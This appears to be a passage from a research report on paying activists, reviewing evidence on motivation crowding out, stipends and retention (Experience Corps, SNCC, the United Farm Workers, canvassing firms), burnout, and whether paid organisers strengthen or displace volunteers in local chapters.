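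Both sides found that praise tends to increase motivation, and that motivation fell when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. The second finding is the most relevant to volunteers, who were already willing to work for nothing. In the same period, Frey and Jegen reviewed the evidence on crowding out in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000) and judged it compelling. They wrote for economists, many of whom had doubted that the effect mattered in practice.

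The results of the puzzle experiments may not carry over to activism. The experiments measured whether people found a task interesting, but activists do plenty of boring work because they want the campaign to win. A year of monthly stipends may also affect people differently from a single payment. The psychologists Reiss and Sushinsky argued in 1975 that experiments that gave rewards only once could not show their long-run effect.

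Gneezy and Rustichini expected that students who had earned a tenth of a shekel per answer would do worse in a later unpaid quiz than students who had never been offered money, but they left testing this to future research. They also pointed out that the psychologists had not established how far the loss of motivation spreads. When Maya's stipend ends, she might give up leafleting but still come to marches, or she might lose interest in the whole campaign, which would be much worse for the movement.

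The German tax records can't settle this, because they show volunteering only when someone receives an allowance for it. A coach who lost the allowance and kept coaching unpaid would look the same in them as one who quit. None of these studies followed activists after a long period of regular payments ended, so what they would do is largely guesswork.

### When crowding out is weak

Crowding out seems weakest when the money doesn't depend on the work. According to Gneezy and Rustichini's review, people didn't lose motivation when they received a fixed sum regardless of performance, or when they learned of the reward only after finishing the task. A monthly stipend is closer to a fixed sum than to the commission the students earned at the door. Frey's warning to charities that rely on volunteers, in *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, was likewise about pay that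 depends on results.

A fixed amount may still come with conditions. If a chapter stops Maya's stipend when she misses two meetings, she has a financial reason to attend, and Deci and his colleagues found that rewards for merely taking part also reduced motivation. A group that avoids this by paying without conditions has to accept that some people will take the money and do little.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily increase effort much, either. For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) gave some door-to-door fundraisers an unexpected rise in their hourly pay. These fundraisers worked harder for the first few hours, but then did no better than those on the original rate.

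Covering someone's costs should also do less harm than rewarding her. If a chapter refunds Maya's £12 train fare, she is no better off than if she had stayed at home, so neither she nor her neighbours can explain her work by the money. But people have to know that the payment only covers costs. The volunteer firefighters in Vermont bought their own lights and sirens for several hundred dollars and trained without pay, so their stipends probably didn't cover what they spent. Yet the stipends had no visible benefit among those who seemed to care about their reputation, perhaps because other people saw only an hourly rate. None of these researchers tested whether describing the same sum as expenses instead of pay makes a difference.

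Crowding out should matter less for people who need the money to take part. A fixed stipend might let Maya drop her Saturday shift at a shop, which would make it easier for her to give her time. In the model, this lowers k and leaves the hourly payment p at zero. Halving k in the earlier example raises her hours from six to eight, as long as other people don't conclude she is in it for the money.

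The German study doesn't support this, because any tendency to leave after the increase came mainly from people in the lower half of the income distribution. But people at the old maximum earned an average of nearly €50,000 a year from their jobs, and the increase was only €25 a month. Few of them can have needed the extra money to keep coaching, whereas £300 a month could determine whether a student has any time for activism.

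## Do stipends keep activists going and prevent burnout?

A stipend may free an activist's time without keeping her in the movement longer. If the campaign itself wears her out, she may quit just as soon as she would have without the money. The closest test of whether stipends improve retention (the share of activists still active after a stated period) involved older Americans who help children learn to read.

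### Tutors with and without a stipend

Experience Corps, which began in 1995, places older volunteers in American primary schools to tutor pupils who are behind in reading. About half of the volunteers receive a stipend, so researchers can compare people who do the same work with and without one. *A Case for Stipends in Volunteer Service* (McBride, Gonzales and colleagues, 2009) makes this comparison among volunteers who joined in 18 cities in 2006. The study was published in 2011 as *Stipends in Volunteer Civic Service*. The researchers interviewed 306 new volunteers by telephone at the start and 263 of them again at the end of the school year, including 83 who had dropped out. The volunteers' average age was 65, and a typical stipend was about $290 a month for 15 hours a week.

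| | With a stipend (146 people) | Without a stipend (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours a week | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Average months served | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Finished the school year | 80% | 55% |
| Gave altruistic reasons for joining | 68% | 68% |
| Not white | 70% | 50% |
| Said the experience fell short of expectations | 4% | 14% |

The programme set no income limit for stipends, but the volunteers who received them had somewhat lower incomes than other volunteers. Both groups were equally likely to say they had joined for altruistic reasons, such as helping children. McBride and colleagues concluded that stipends don't necessarily attract less altruistic people, but do bring in people who might otherwise stay out. Of the stipend recipients, 63 percent said that taking part without the money would have been hard or impossible. For 27 percent, the stipend didn't cover the costs of volunteering.

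The difference in retention looks large, but the stipend may not have caused it. Volunteers could get the stipend only if they promised to serve a set number of hours a week for the whole school year. People who expected to move or care for a sick husband had reason not to promise, and they were also more likely to quit.

For example, suppose that 100 people volunteer and that money has no effect on how long they stay. Fifty know they will be free all year, and 90 percent of them finish. The other fifty are unsure, and half of them finish. The programme offers a stipend to anyone who promises a full year, and 40 of the people who know they will be free accept, along with 10 of those who are unsure. Of the 50 with a stipend, 41 finish the year (82 percent), compared with 29 of the 50 without one (58 percent). This 24-point gap is almost as large as the real one, even though the stipend did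 not make anyone stay longer.

Other differences could have pushed the result the opposite way. Poorer volunteers may find it harder to stay, so the comparison could understate how much the stipend helped them. McBride and colleagues did not adjust the retention figures for income, city or anything else, and they warned that the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. They also followed people for only one school year.

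They suggested that stipends could pay for themselves, because replacing volunteers takes time and money. Their averages allow a rough estimate of the cost per hour. Volunteers with a stipend gave about 460 hours over the year, and those without one gave about 180. At $290 a month, the stipend cost about $2,100 per person, or about $4.50 an hour. If it caused the whole difference in hours, each extra hour cost about $7.50, because the programme also paid for hours it would have received for free.

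Studies of AmeriCorps, a national service programme in which everyone receives a stipend, suggest that retention also depends on things other than the stipend. According to McBride and colleagues, Mesch and co-authors found in 1998 that members who valued the stipend more did not serve longer. Tschirhart found that older members were more likely to drop out if they thought their work was ineffective. *Institutional Predictors of Volunteer Retention* (2011) compared 107 AmeriCorps sites and found that members were more likely to finish their term at sites that gave them a say in planning the work, matched it to their career interests, helped them find a mentor and had them reflect on the work with others. A campaign group could do all four without paying anyone, but sites that did these things may also have differed in other ways that helped keep members.

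### Ten dollars a week in Mississippi

Activists can face longer hours and more danger than tutors. Field staff of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a civil rights group that students founded in 1960, risked arrest and lived for months or years in the rural American South, where they organised black residents to register to vote. Most of them received $10 a week, or $9.64 after tax, and even that did not always arrive, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Fundraising & the New York Office*. The Civil Rights Movement Archive (2011) estimates that this pay was worth about $70 in 2010 money. It also holds a note in which James Forman, SNCC's executive secretary, asked the office manager to give one worker $40 for the past four weeks, or at least something if the full amount was not available.

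Organisers could not live on $10 a week alone. *A Suggested Program of Support for the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee* (1962), an appeal for donations, explains that they relied as far as possible on the hospitality of local people. SNCC also reimbursed them for unavoidable costs such as car repairs and medical bills. A modern group that copied the cash payment without the free beds and meals would be offering far less. Office staff earned more, roughly $40 to $100 a week in a staff list from SNCC (1964).

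Even low pay became expensive as the staff grew. According to SNCC Digital Gateway, by the end of 1964 SNCC needed around $15,000 every two weeks for payroll, or about $390,000 a year. Its New York office, the centre of its fundraising, had brought in $350,000 by that October.

People who weren't on the payroll ran out of money first. *Subsistence for Volunteers in Mississippi (Freedom Force)* (1964) is a SNCC worker's appeal on behalf of about 150 volunteers who needed money for food and toothpaste. She had hoped that supporters in the North would each "adopt" a few of them, but very few groups did. The volunteers were borrowing from field staff who had only $9.64 a week. One volunteer who taught in the movement's schools wrote that SNCC had promised support to everyone who stayed on after the summer, and that without it she would have to leave the state. The SNCC worker also feared that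 volunteers would take jobs and no longer be able to work for the movement full-time.

A very small payment could decide whether these people stayed. The appeal doesn't establish how many eventually left, but the activists it describes were committed, already doing the work, and had no other income, so money could have helped them.

Paying only some activists caused a different problem. *The Mississippi Staff Salary Story* (Jewett, 1965) describes it among workers for the Congress of Racial Equality, which ran projects in Mississippi alongside SNCC. Who got paid depended on who had happened to attend one meeting the previous summer, so some workers received a pay cheque while equally experienced people working next to them received nothing.

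The staff agreed to base pay on financial need and to let anyone ask for a review at any time. Jewett's first draft of the new scale cut 13 people from $25 a week to $15 and gave $15 to 13 people who had been receiving nothing. It raised one worker from $40 to $50 and left five others at $25. The weekly payroll would rise from $490 to $565. The staff had volunteered for the cut, partly because they thought the old rates were more than they needed. Staff might respond very differently if donors or a head office imposed the same cut.

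Money could do little about the other pressures on civil rights workers. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who worked with them, diagnosed "battle fatigue", according to The New Republic's *Freedom Summer's Shrink*. He saw exhaustion, despair and rage in students who faced jail, beatings and the murder of their friends. In a later interview with Sinsheimer, Coles recalled writing an early article about this weariness and linked the weariness to the bitterness that eventually turned activists against one another.

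### Five dollars a week and a vote on salaries

The United Farm Workers (UFW), Cesar Chavez's Californian union, went further than SNCC and made low pay a principle. Most of its staff in the 1970s received $5 a week plus free room and board. In *Decisions of Long Ago Shape the Union Today*, the Los Angeles Times reconstructed what happened to them from letters, minutes, tapes of meetings and scores of interviews. Some stayed a long time on these terms. Larry Tramutola worked for the union for 11 years. Ellen Eggers, who had volunteered as a student, came back after law school for the usual $5 a week.

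The union's 18 lawyers were an exception, earning about $600 a month. In the spring of 1978, each of them asked for another $400. Chavez turned the request into a decision about whether the union should have paid staff at all. He argued that the lawyers were unwilling to sacrifice like everyone else, and that giving in would end the volunteer organisation.

Jerry Cohen, the chief lawyer, and Marshall Ganz, a leading organiser, disagreed. They said the union needed professionals who could afford to stay, especially as its contracts in Salinas, one of its strongholds, were about to expire. The argument became so heated that the board adjourned for ten days. Chavez then won by one vote, and most of the lawyers soon left.

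Low pay may not explain why the lawyers left. Cohen told the newspaper, "It wasn't about money; it was about control." His team worked in Salinas because he refused to live at the union's remote mountain headquarters, and Chavez had resented this for some time. After the vote, a smaller legal team at headquarters took over. The lawyers had therefore lost their raise, their independence and much of their influence at once, and any of these could have made them leave.

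Many others left for reasons unconnected with pay. Chavez had adopted a group exercise from a drug rehabilitation centre in which a dozen people took turns hurling abuse at one another. For more than a year, he required staff to drive up to five hours each weekend to take part. At a meeting in April 1977, he and his allies denounced and expelled volunteers for offences ranging from smoking cannabis to betraying the union. Eliseo Medina, whom many expected to succeed Chavez, resigned the next year because he thought the union had stopped concentrating on organising farm workers. The union had won 13 workplace elections in the three months he ran its organising department.

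Dolores Huerta, who founded the union with Chavez, defended him. She said that he had received death threats and that insiders who wanted to run the union themselves were attacking it. But several people who took part in the purges later regretted it. Tramutola said he could put up with a great deal as long as he saw the union making a difference. This fits the AmeriCorps finding that older members tended to quit when they thought their work was ineffective. Activists may be much more willing to accept very low pay while they are winning.

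A salary didn't protect people from the conflict. In 1980, farm workers elected about a dozen colleagues as full-time union representatives. Their employers paid them under the new contracts, so they were in effect the only UFW staff with salaries. They were popular with the workers and good at winning elections, but by 1982 Chavez had driven out the dissenting members of the board and staff, as well as the next generation of leaders in the fields.

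The dispute is often cited as a warning about low pay, and it partly supports that warning, since a lawyer with a family can't live on low pay forever. But the people who left had also lived through purges and a change of direction, so we can't tell from this case how many would have stayed for a higher salary.

### Canvassers paid to meet a quota

SNCC and the UFW paid people to live with a movement, while canvassing companies hire people for a job that usually lasts a summer. The best-known study of these companies, sociologist Dana Fisher's *Activism, Inc.* (2006), examined the Fund for Public Interest Research, which raised money and recruited members for groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

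*Civic Engagement and the Canvass* (Fisher and McInerney, 2005) draws on interviews with 115 canvassers at six of the Fund's offices, chosen at random within different regions, in the summer of 2003. The team also surveyed the canvassers to compare them with young Americans in general. In the second half of 2004, the team managed to interview about two thirds of the canvassers again.

The canvassers were 22 years old on average, and most were students. They knew more about politics than other people their age and discussed it much more often. Some came for the money, but most said they wanted to make a difference. One canvasser in Portland took the job to earn $1,500 for a computer and a bed. He made that in his first two pay cheques and stayed because he liked the people.

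At an event reported by The Washington Times (2006), Fisher said that a year later only 12 of the 115 still worked for the Fund and four worked for other political organisations. She said the rest had felt like "replaceable cogs" and most were burning out and losing interest in politics altogether. Stanford University Press's summary of *Activism, Inc.* mentions long hours, minimum pay, weekly fundraising quotas and scripts that canvassers had to memorise without necessarily understanding the issues. Canvassers also moved constantly between campaigns. In *The Activism Industry*, Fisher recalled asking an experienced canvasser about Save the Children just before he went out to raise money for it, and he said she probably knew as much about it as he did.

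Most students who take a summer job expect to leave when term starts, and the retention rate of about 10 percent does not separate them from those who had hoped to stay. The rate may also overstate how long new recruits last, because a researcher who visits an office will miss most of the people who lasted only a few days and meet nearly everyone who stayed all summer. Greg Bloom, in *Do You Have a Minute for …?*, put the average career in canvassing at two weeks.

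Leaving the job also doesn't mean giving up on politics. Heather Booth, an organiser since the civil rights movement, made this point in The American Prospect's *Door-to-Door Democracy*, using Fisher's own results. Within a year, 79 percent of the former canvassers had attended a public meeting, 77 percent had voted in a state or national election and 72 percent had joined a protest or boycott. These figures suggest that canvassing didn't put most of them off politics.

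They don't prove that canvassing made people more active either. The canvassers were unusually interested in politics before they started, and nobody followed a similar group who had spent the summer doing something else. Canvassers who had lost interest may also have been less willing to give a second interview. The Fund's national canvass director complained that Fisher had not told the Fund that she had worked there in 1993 and resigned because she disagreed with its tactics.

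Bloom wrote that canvassers often made less than the minimum wage. But the two workers he interviewed in Los Angeles, who had stayed for four and five years, said that they and their colleagues were not really asking for raises when they formed a union in 2005. They complained about missing pay, mishandled expenses, unpaid breaks, complicated quotas and the sudden firing of people who had worked hard for months. Christian Miller, one of the two workers, said that the money was enough to live on and that he enjoyed the work. The Fund closed his office about a year after the staff asked for a union.

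Quotas also make it hard to interpret turnover, because many canvassers don't choose to leave. At another company, Grassroots Campaigns, new workers had to raise $130 on at least one of their first three days or lose the job, according to In These Times' *Canvassing for Progressive Causes*. After that, they had to average $130 a day each week. A higher wage would probably make more people want to stay, but each person would also have to raise more to cover her own cost.

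### What burnout means

People leave movements for many reasons besides burnout. Driscoll (2020) treats burnout as one form of dropping out, which means ending one's activism for any reason. A canvasser who quits to return to university has dropped out without burning out, whereas one who wants to continue but can no longer face it has burned out.

Research on burnout began with paid work, especially jobs such as nursing and social work. The psychologist Christina Maslach identified three components: exhaustion, cynicism or detachment from the people one is supposed to help, and a sense that one's work achieves little. An activist can have one without the others. Someone who sleeps for a weekend after a big march is exhausted, but she isn't burned out if she comes back on Monday keen to plan the next one.

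The education researcher Paul Gorski and various colleagues studied burnout by interviewing human rights activists in 2015, racial justice activists in 2017 and animal rights activists in 2019. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, summarises the studies in its article *Emotional Labor, Burnout, And Animal Advocacy*. The activists described worsening physical and emotional health and a loss of hope. The loss of hope is close to Maslach's third component, but it may go deeper in a movement, because an activist may work for ten years on a law that never passes, while even a tired nurse can see patients recover.

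Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising (2019) interviewed 17 animal rights activists in the United States at length to understand how they experienced burnout. Their paper, *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry*, defines burnout as stress that builds up until a once-committed activist has to cut back or stop. According to Simpson (2019), in *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist "Burnout"*, the interviewees included both volunteers and salaried employees of animal rights organisations.

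Gorski and colleagues sorted the causes of burnout into three groups. The first came from activists' own motives and psychology, such as guilt about not doing enough. The second came from the culture of their organisations and of the movement. The third was infighting and marginalisation, including racist and sexist treatment by other activists. In *No One's Paying Me To Cry*, Faunalytics reports that activists also struggled with the slow pace of change and with legal and political resistance.

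Interviews like these can show what burnout feels like and reveal causes that a questionnaire might miss. They can't show how common each cause is, since 17 people are too few and the researchers deliberately looked for activists who had burned out. They also can't show whether those activists faced more conflict than those who didn't burn out, since someone who lasted twenty years might describe just as much infighting.

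### Causes that money can and cannot ease

Stipends are most useful when activists are tired because they have too little money. *As the World Burns, Organizers Are Burning Out*, in The Nation, describes American organisers who take second jobs, such as bartending, because organising doesn't pay enough to live on. A larger payment could let them give up those shifts. It could also pay off a debt, cover childcare or spare an activist from having to borrow from colleagues, as SNCC's volunteers had to. *Emotional Labor, Burnout, And Animal Advocacy* lists financial vulnerability among the causes of burnout, alongside attacks by opponents.

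Whether a stipend gives an activist more rest depends on what the group expects in return. Suppose Priya works 20 hours a week in a shop for £12 an hour and campaigns for another 20. A stipend of £300 a month equals her pay for 25 hours, so she can cut about six hours of shop work a week. If she keeps that time for herself, her working week falls from 40 hours to 34. If her chapter expects six more hours of campaigning, she still works 40 hours, 26 of them on the campaigning that is wearing her out.

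A stipend can help with overwork only if it frees time in this way. If one person runs the mailing list, chairs the meetings and answers the press, paying her more leaves her with the same three jobs. The group might do more to prevent burnout by spending the £300 on a few hours of help with the mailing list.

Guilt is harder to relieve with money and may get worse. An activist who already feels she should do more might feel she owes the movement extra work once it pays her, particularly if she knows the donations came from people with little to spare. Payment may also relieve guilt, because it lets her see activism as a job with working hours. The interview studies identify guilt as a problem but do not establish which of these reactions is more common.

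A stipend is even less likely to reduce infighting. Payments can start a dispute, as they did in Mississippi, if people can't see why one activist is paid and another isn't. Racism and sexism in a group will drive people out whether or not they are paid. A salary may keep someone in such a group longer because she can't afford to leave, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

Money also can't make a hopeless campaign succeed. It may help indirectly by paying for work that produces a visible win, and Tramutola's experience suggests that visible wins can make up for a lot. Such wins could be especially hard for AI risk groups to get, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, activists have little sign that they helped prevent it. They may need smaller goals, such as winning over one member of parliament, to see that their work has any effect.

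### Paid staff burn out too

Burnout is not rare among organisers who earn a living from the work, which suggests that pay does not prevent it. Re:power, an American group that trains organisers, surveyed 349 of them about their worries for the near and distant future. The Nation reports that burnout, low pay and institutional barriers to winning power were the main concerns at every time scale. Most respondents expected to be organising in six months to a year, but only 32 percent expected to be doing so in five years.

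The organisers surveyed may have been burning out because their pay was too low, which was also a leading worry. Well over half of American organisers could expect to earn between $18,500 and $34,000 a year, according to ZipRecruiter figures cited by The Nation. But respondents also described problems that higher pay would not remove. Organisers of colour in particular felt that conditions in their communities were not improving however hard they worked. Expecting to leave within five years doesn't prove burnout either, because many people change jobs in that time. We can't tell how much of the problem is due to pay without comparable answers from volunteers or better-paid organisers.

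Union organising is a useful comparison because it is an established occupation. Rooks (2003), in *The Cowboy Mentality*, interviewed American union organisers about their commitment to the work. She found a culture that nobody had designed to keep people in the job. People saw organising as more than a job and as superior to other work in the labour movement, and thought it was best experienced with the intensity of a military boot camp.

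The intensity strengthened some organisers' commitment, much as the chanting and cheering in the canvass office did for the young people Fisher met. Others felt alienated and excluded, which pushed them away from the job. Women and people of colour were the most likely to feel this way, so the culture undermined unions' efforts at the time to recruit a more diverse staff. A group that asks only its long-serving organisers what keeps them going may conclude that everyone thrives on pressure, because the people who disliked it have already left.

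Paid activists might burn out more than volunteers because they usually work longer hours, spend more time on the movement's conflicts and have fewer friends or colleagues outside it. They may also find it harder to take a break, since an exhausted organiser who skips a month of meetings risks losing the income that pays her rent. On the other hand, a volunteer with a full-time job may be campaigning late at night while her paid colleague is asleep. None of these studies compared burnout in similar paid and unpaid activists, so there is little evidence for either possibility.

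The Experience Corps study comes closest to such a comparison, although it measured satisfaction, not burnout. Tutors with a stipend averaged 24.4 on a 7-to-28 scale of how much they felt they and others had gained from their work, and those without one averaged 21.5. About half of this difference remained after McBride and colleagues adjusted for the tutors' backgrounds, weekly hours and length of service. The stipended tutors worked nearly twice as many hours, which evidently had not made them miserable. But spending 15 hours a week helping children learn to read is very different from working full-time in a movement that might be losing.

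How reliably the money arrives may matter as much as the amount. Organisers told re:power that funding tended to come in booms and busts, and that even during a boom it sometimes arrived too late to be useful. Karundi Williams, who ran re:power, told The Nation that short-term money can itself cause burnout by pushing people through one sprint after another. Each time funding falls, experienced staff leave, and those who remain have to train new people when it returns. A stipend of £300 a month for two years may therefore help an activist more than £600 a month for one, even though the total is the same, because she can plan around it and doesn't have to spend the second half of the first year looking for other work.

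## Do paid organisers strengthen local chapters or displace volunteers?

Paying one activist also affects the volunteers who work with her. Suppose Leila leads a chapter of twelve volunteers and starts receiving a stipend. The stipend gives her time to visit people who have shown interest, and the chapter may grow. But she may also take over the newsletter and press calls, and the two members who used to handle them may drift away because they are no longer needed.

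Social scientists have theories for both outcomes. Robert Michels, writing in the 1910s about political parties, proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", in which leaders run an organisation cautiously to protect it and their own careers, and ordinary members lose their say. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that building formal organisations diverts poor people from disruptive protest, their most effective tactic. McCarthy and Zald thought staff could speak for people who take no part. Other researchers have described organisers who recruit volunteers, train them and make their work easier.

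Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, argued that paid staff usually erode some volunteer activism, replace some and facilitate some, often all at once. Staff can improve one dimension of activism while harming another. Kleidman looked at how many people take part, for how long and how intensely, how freely they choose their own work, how rooted they are in a community and how much they achieve. A head office that sends every chapter a finished leaflet, for example, may bring out more volunteers but leave them less to decide.

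### Three American peace campaigns

Kleidman compared the main organisations behind three peace campaigns, using their archives, interviews and his own experience as an activist in the most recent campaign. Staff from existing peace groups helped start all three campaigns. Each grew quickly, had some early success and then declined.

| Organisation | Paid staff at peak | Highest annual budget | Chapters | Volunteers |
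|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Peace Campaign (1936–37) | 200 | Almost $2 million | Almost 1,700 | 3,000–4,000 |
| SANE (1957–63) | 12 | $760,000 | 175 | 4,000–7,000 |
| Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign (1979–86) | 25 national, 55 state and local | $1.3 million (national office) | 1,800 | 45,000–72,000 |

The Emergency Peace Campaign tried to keep the United States neutral as the Second World War approached. Most of its money came from wealthy Quaker families, and its leaders spent it on staff who lobbied Congress, handled publicity and sent well-known speakers on tour. Most chapters had only one or two people, who helped run meetings the national office had planned. The leaders wanted it this way because they thought the public already agreed with them, and because the pacifist groups behind the campaign feared creating a rival. Staff therefore replaced volunteers, and the leaders' plans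 discouraged new volunteers from joining.

Yet many of these staff were nearly volunteers themselves. They accepted subsistence pay for what they saw as a short emergency and expected to return to other jobs, so the money let committed people do more. A former assistant director told Kleidman that people from the campaign became the core of the next generation of American pacifists.

SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, campaigned against atomic testing. Its founders planned to lobby officials and expected little from local groups, but people who saw its early publicity set up chapters themselves. The staff was too small to control these chapters closely, and some staff members spent part of their time teaching local leaders political and organisational skills. When members of Congress accused SANE of harbouring communists, many volunteers thought the top staff's response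 was timid, and many left. Staff also began requiring chapters to obtain a charter, which reduced the chapters' independence.

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which wanted to halt the arms race, set out from the start to build local groups. One of its most successful tactics, putting the freeze to a local vote, came from Randy Kehler, a paid organiser at a peace centre in western Massachusetts. In his 1980 campaign, the freeze won in 59 of 62 towns, even as Ronald Reagan was winning the presidency. Volunteers elsewhere copied the idea. The national office employed two travelling organisers and two field coordinators, ran training workshops and urged chapters to adapt the campaign to local conditions.

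Later the staff also did some harm. Once leading Democrats had taken up the freeze, the national office moved money and staff time from the chapters to Washington. Sympathetic critics thought the staff had handed leadership to politicians and let the campaign lose momentum.

The Emergency Peace Campaign had 15 to 20 volunteers for every paid worker, while the Freeze had roughly 560 to 900. SANE had at least 250, even by Kleidman's lower estimate of its volunteers. These ratios show that a large staff can go with few volunteers or with many. They don't measure what one more organiser would have achieved, since SANE's chapters largely formed on their own and some people volunteered because they feared nuclear weapons. Kleidman attributes much of the difference to what the leaders wanted volunteers for, but a comparison of three campaigns in three different decades can't separate the effect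 of the leaders' plans from that of the politics of the time.

Groups that rely on volunteers can also lack local roots. SANE's more radical sister organisation, the Committee for Nonviolent Action, had one paid worker. Its volunteers sailed into Pacific test zones and blockaded missile sites, sometimes breaking the law, and then went home. It had no chapters and few ties to the places where it protested.

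### Why a strong head office can have empty chapters

The John Birch Society, an anti-communist organisation, shows how little paid organisers may achieve. In the early 1980s it had a budget of about $6 million, 60,000 to 100,000 members, perhaps 4,000 chapters and paid field staff to support them. For *Contradictions Between National and Local Organizational Strength* (Oliver and Furman, 1989), Furman joined a chapter and observed it for a year.

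He found almost nothing to observe. The chapter had about 12 members, but no more than four had ever attended the same meeting. The first two meetings planned during his year there were cancelled because only he and the chapter leader intended to come. Three people attended the next one and wrote letters to Congress. The chapter's leaflets and anti-tax billboard were really the work of the leader and his friends and relatives, most of whom were not members.

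The Society did not neglect its chapters. Its field staff seemed to give personal attention to everyone who showed interest, and after three months a coordinator asked Furman to lead a chapter. Oliver and Furman blamed the founder Robert Welch's design for the organisation. He copied the small, secret cells of the Communist Party and limited each chapter to 30 people. But the Party required its members to be active, whereas the Society let them just pay dues. If one member in ten was active, a full chapter had three activists, and secrecy stopped them from finding the three in the next chapter.

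Oliver and Furman thought this was an extreme case of a common problem in which national offices mainly need money while chapters need activists. A national office can raise its money from "paper members", who give a little and do nothing else. Many of them join because donating takes less effort than taking part, or because they like to think of themselves as members. A chapter leader who receives a list of 200 local members may think she has 200 potential activists, when most have already done all they intend to do. If she keeps trying and failing to get them involved, she may wrongly conclude that she is a bad organiser.

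Belonging to a national organisation also creates work for a local chapter. Head office asks for reports, dues and responses to its appeals, while people who come to a meeting to stop a local missile factory want to discuss that. Oliver and Furman estimated that even a healthy local group usually depends on fewer than 20 very active people, and often fewer than ten, so a chapter loses much of its strength if three of them spend their evenings on paperwork.

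The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, seemed to have avoided this problem. It too had many paper members, but its chapters could cover an area large enough to include plenty of activists. Members chose which issue to work on, and a small committee handled the paperwork at separate meetings. A paid organiser might help in the same way by taking over a chapter's paperwork, but would make things worse by bringing more instructions from head office.

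Furman observed only one chapter, and the Society's secrecy makes it hard to know how typical that chapter was. A former regional coordinator's memoir describes similar apathy in the 1960s, but much of the wider argument is based on what Oliver and Furman had seen in other movements.

*My 'Grassroots' Identity Crisis*, an organiser's essay about animal advocacy, describes a similar pattern. The Humane League began as a volunteer group in Philadelphia and grew into one of the largest American charities for farmed animals. The essay's author, who had belonged to one of three rival volunteer-based groups, recalls that the League employed more people to recruit volunteers than all three combined, yet could barely get three volunteers to a protest in a major city. But the author came to doubt that professional staff were the cause, because the Democratic Party pays its consultants very well and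 still attracts large numbers of volunteers at every presidential election.

### Organisers who built a membership

Staff seem more useful when they do work that volunteers struggle to keep up. Suzanne Staggenborg studied American pro-choice groups in 1988 and found, in Kleidman's summary, that professionals made volunteers more effective and kept them active for longer by coordinating the work, training people and giving the groups a more formal structure. She emphasised that paid staff are reliably available for routine tasks such as fundraising and talking to journalists. She also thought that professional managers usually joined existing groups and were likely to care a great deal about the cause.

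According to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, becoming more professional helped the abortion rights organisation NARAL survive, lobby and go to court. Meanwhile, local activists protected clinics and escorted women past protesters. Paid and unpaid people did different jobs, which reduced the risk of one displacing the other. Attacks by opponents of abortion also brought people into the movement, so its growth was not due to staff alone.

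In *Movement Professionalization*, Holland (2004) followed one group more closely. The Tennessee group, Solutions to Issues of Concern to Knoxvillians, began in 1982 as a campaign to save health care for people who couldn't afford it. Holland interviewed 42 members, studied the group's records from 1982 to 1999 and took part in its work from 1996, including as a board member.

About 150 people joined the first campaign, which won before the group had any staff of its own. But the group had a paid organiser from the beginning, because the local legal aid office employed its founder to organise communities. In 1984 the group used its first grant to hire its own organiser, after leaving the money in the bank for several months because members were afraid of misusing it. By the end of 1986 it had a budget of more than $50,000 and three more staff.

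The group then declined and recovered twice, and each recovery followed the hiring of a new director. The director who arrived in 1991 won several grants and persuaded members to campaign on care for pregnant women. They phoned 57 local obstetricians and gynaecologists and found only two who would accept new patients with Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They then organised a public meeting with 16 other organisations, after which officials promised to improve access to care.

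The next director, hired in late 1995, found 800 names on the membership list. Only 80 were left after the director had long-inactive members removed. Volunteers then looked for new members in poor neighbourhoods, and by 1997 the group had 200. Membership lists are a poor way to judge an organiser, since this one had shrunk by three quarters while the group's real membership more than doubled.

Holland concluded that professional staff had been good for the group, and the case refutes the idea that such staff always drive out local members. Most of the group's money came from large foundations, yet members voted on its campaigns, and long-standing volunteers monitored the staff. But other things usually changed too when the group hired a director. In 1996 Congress cut welfare benefits, which gave poor residents an urgent reason to join just as the group was recruiting. Volunteers had also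 organised the search for each new director, so their renewed energy may have caused both the hiring and the growth.

Having staff was not enough either. Part of the first decline happened while the group employed several organisers, one of whom the founder remembered as very disruptive. A bad paid organiser may be harder to remove than a bad volunteer.

### Do people do less when they expect others to do more?

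Even a good organiser might lead volunteers to do less because somebody else is doing the work. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this in a field experiment with a large party in Western Europe. About eight weeks before a national election, 1,411 of the party's supporters answered a survey without knowing they were in an experiment. Half guessed that no more than 10 percent of party members planned to go canvassing. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the sample that 37 percent of members in an earlier survey had said they would.

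Supporters who received this figure planned about one day less of canvassing than the rest, who averaged about four days. Records from the party's phone app show that they also knocked on an average of 13 fewer doors than the comparison group's 35, a fall of 38 percent. They were about as likely as the others to canvass at all, so the main change was in how much they did.

The result for doors is less certain than the result for plans: its margin of error runs from no difference to a fall of about 27 doors. Among supporters who had guessed too low, the information raised estimates of the share of members who would actually canvass by only about five percentage points. A 38 percent fall in effort seems large for such a small change in belief, and the true effect may well be smaller. Free-riding would lead supporters who had guessed too high to do more after learning the true figure. They also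 seemed to do less, but there were too few of them to be sure.

People with weak ties to the party cut back most. Long-time members and people who had canvassed before showed no consistent tendency to cut back. The effect also seemed weaker where local members felt close to one another. If local chapters work the same way, an organiser who does everything herself is most likely to lose newcomers, and volunteers who are friends with one another are less likely to leave.

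In a separate survey, Hager and colleagues asked 150 activists what they would do if they learned that others were doing more. Thirty-five percent said they would do less, 18 percent said they would do more and 47 percent said they wouldn't change. Most of those who would do less gave reasons that amounted to free-riding. Those who would do more often mentioned enjoying the work, feeling part of the party or expecting canvassing to achieve more when many people did it.

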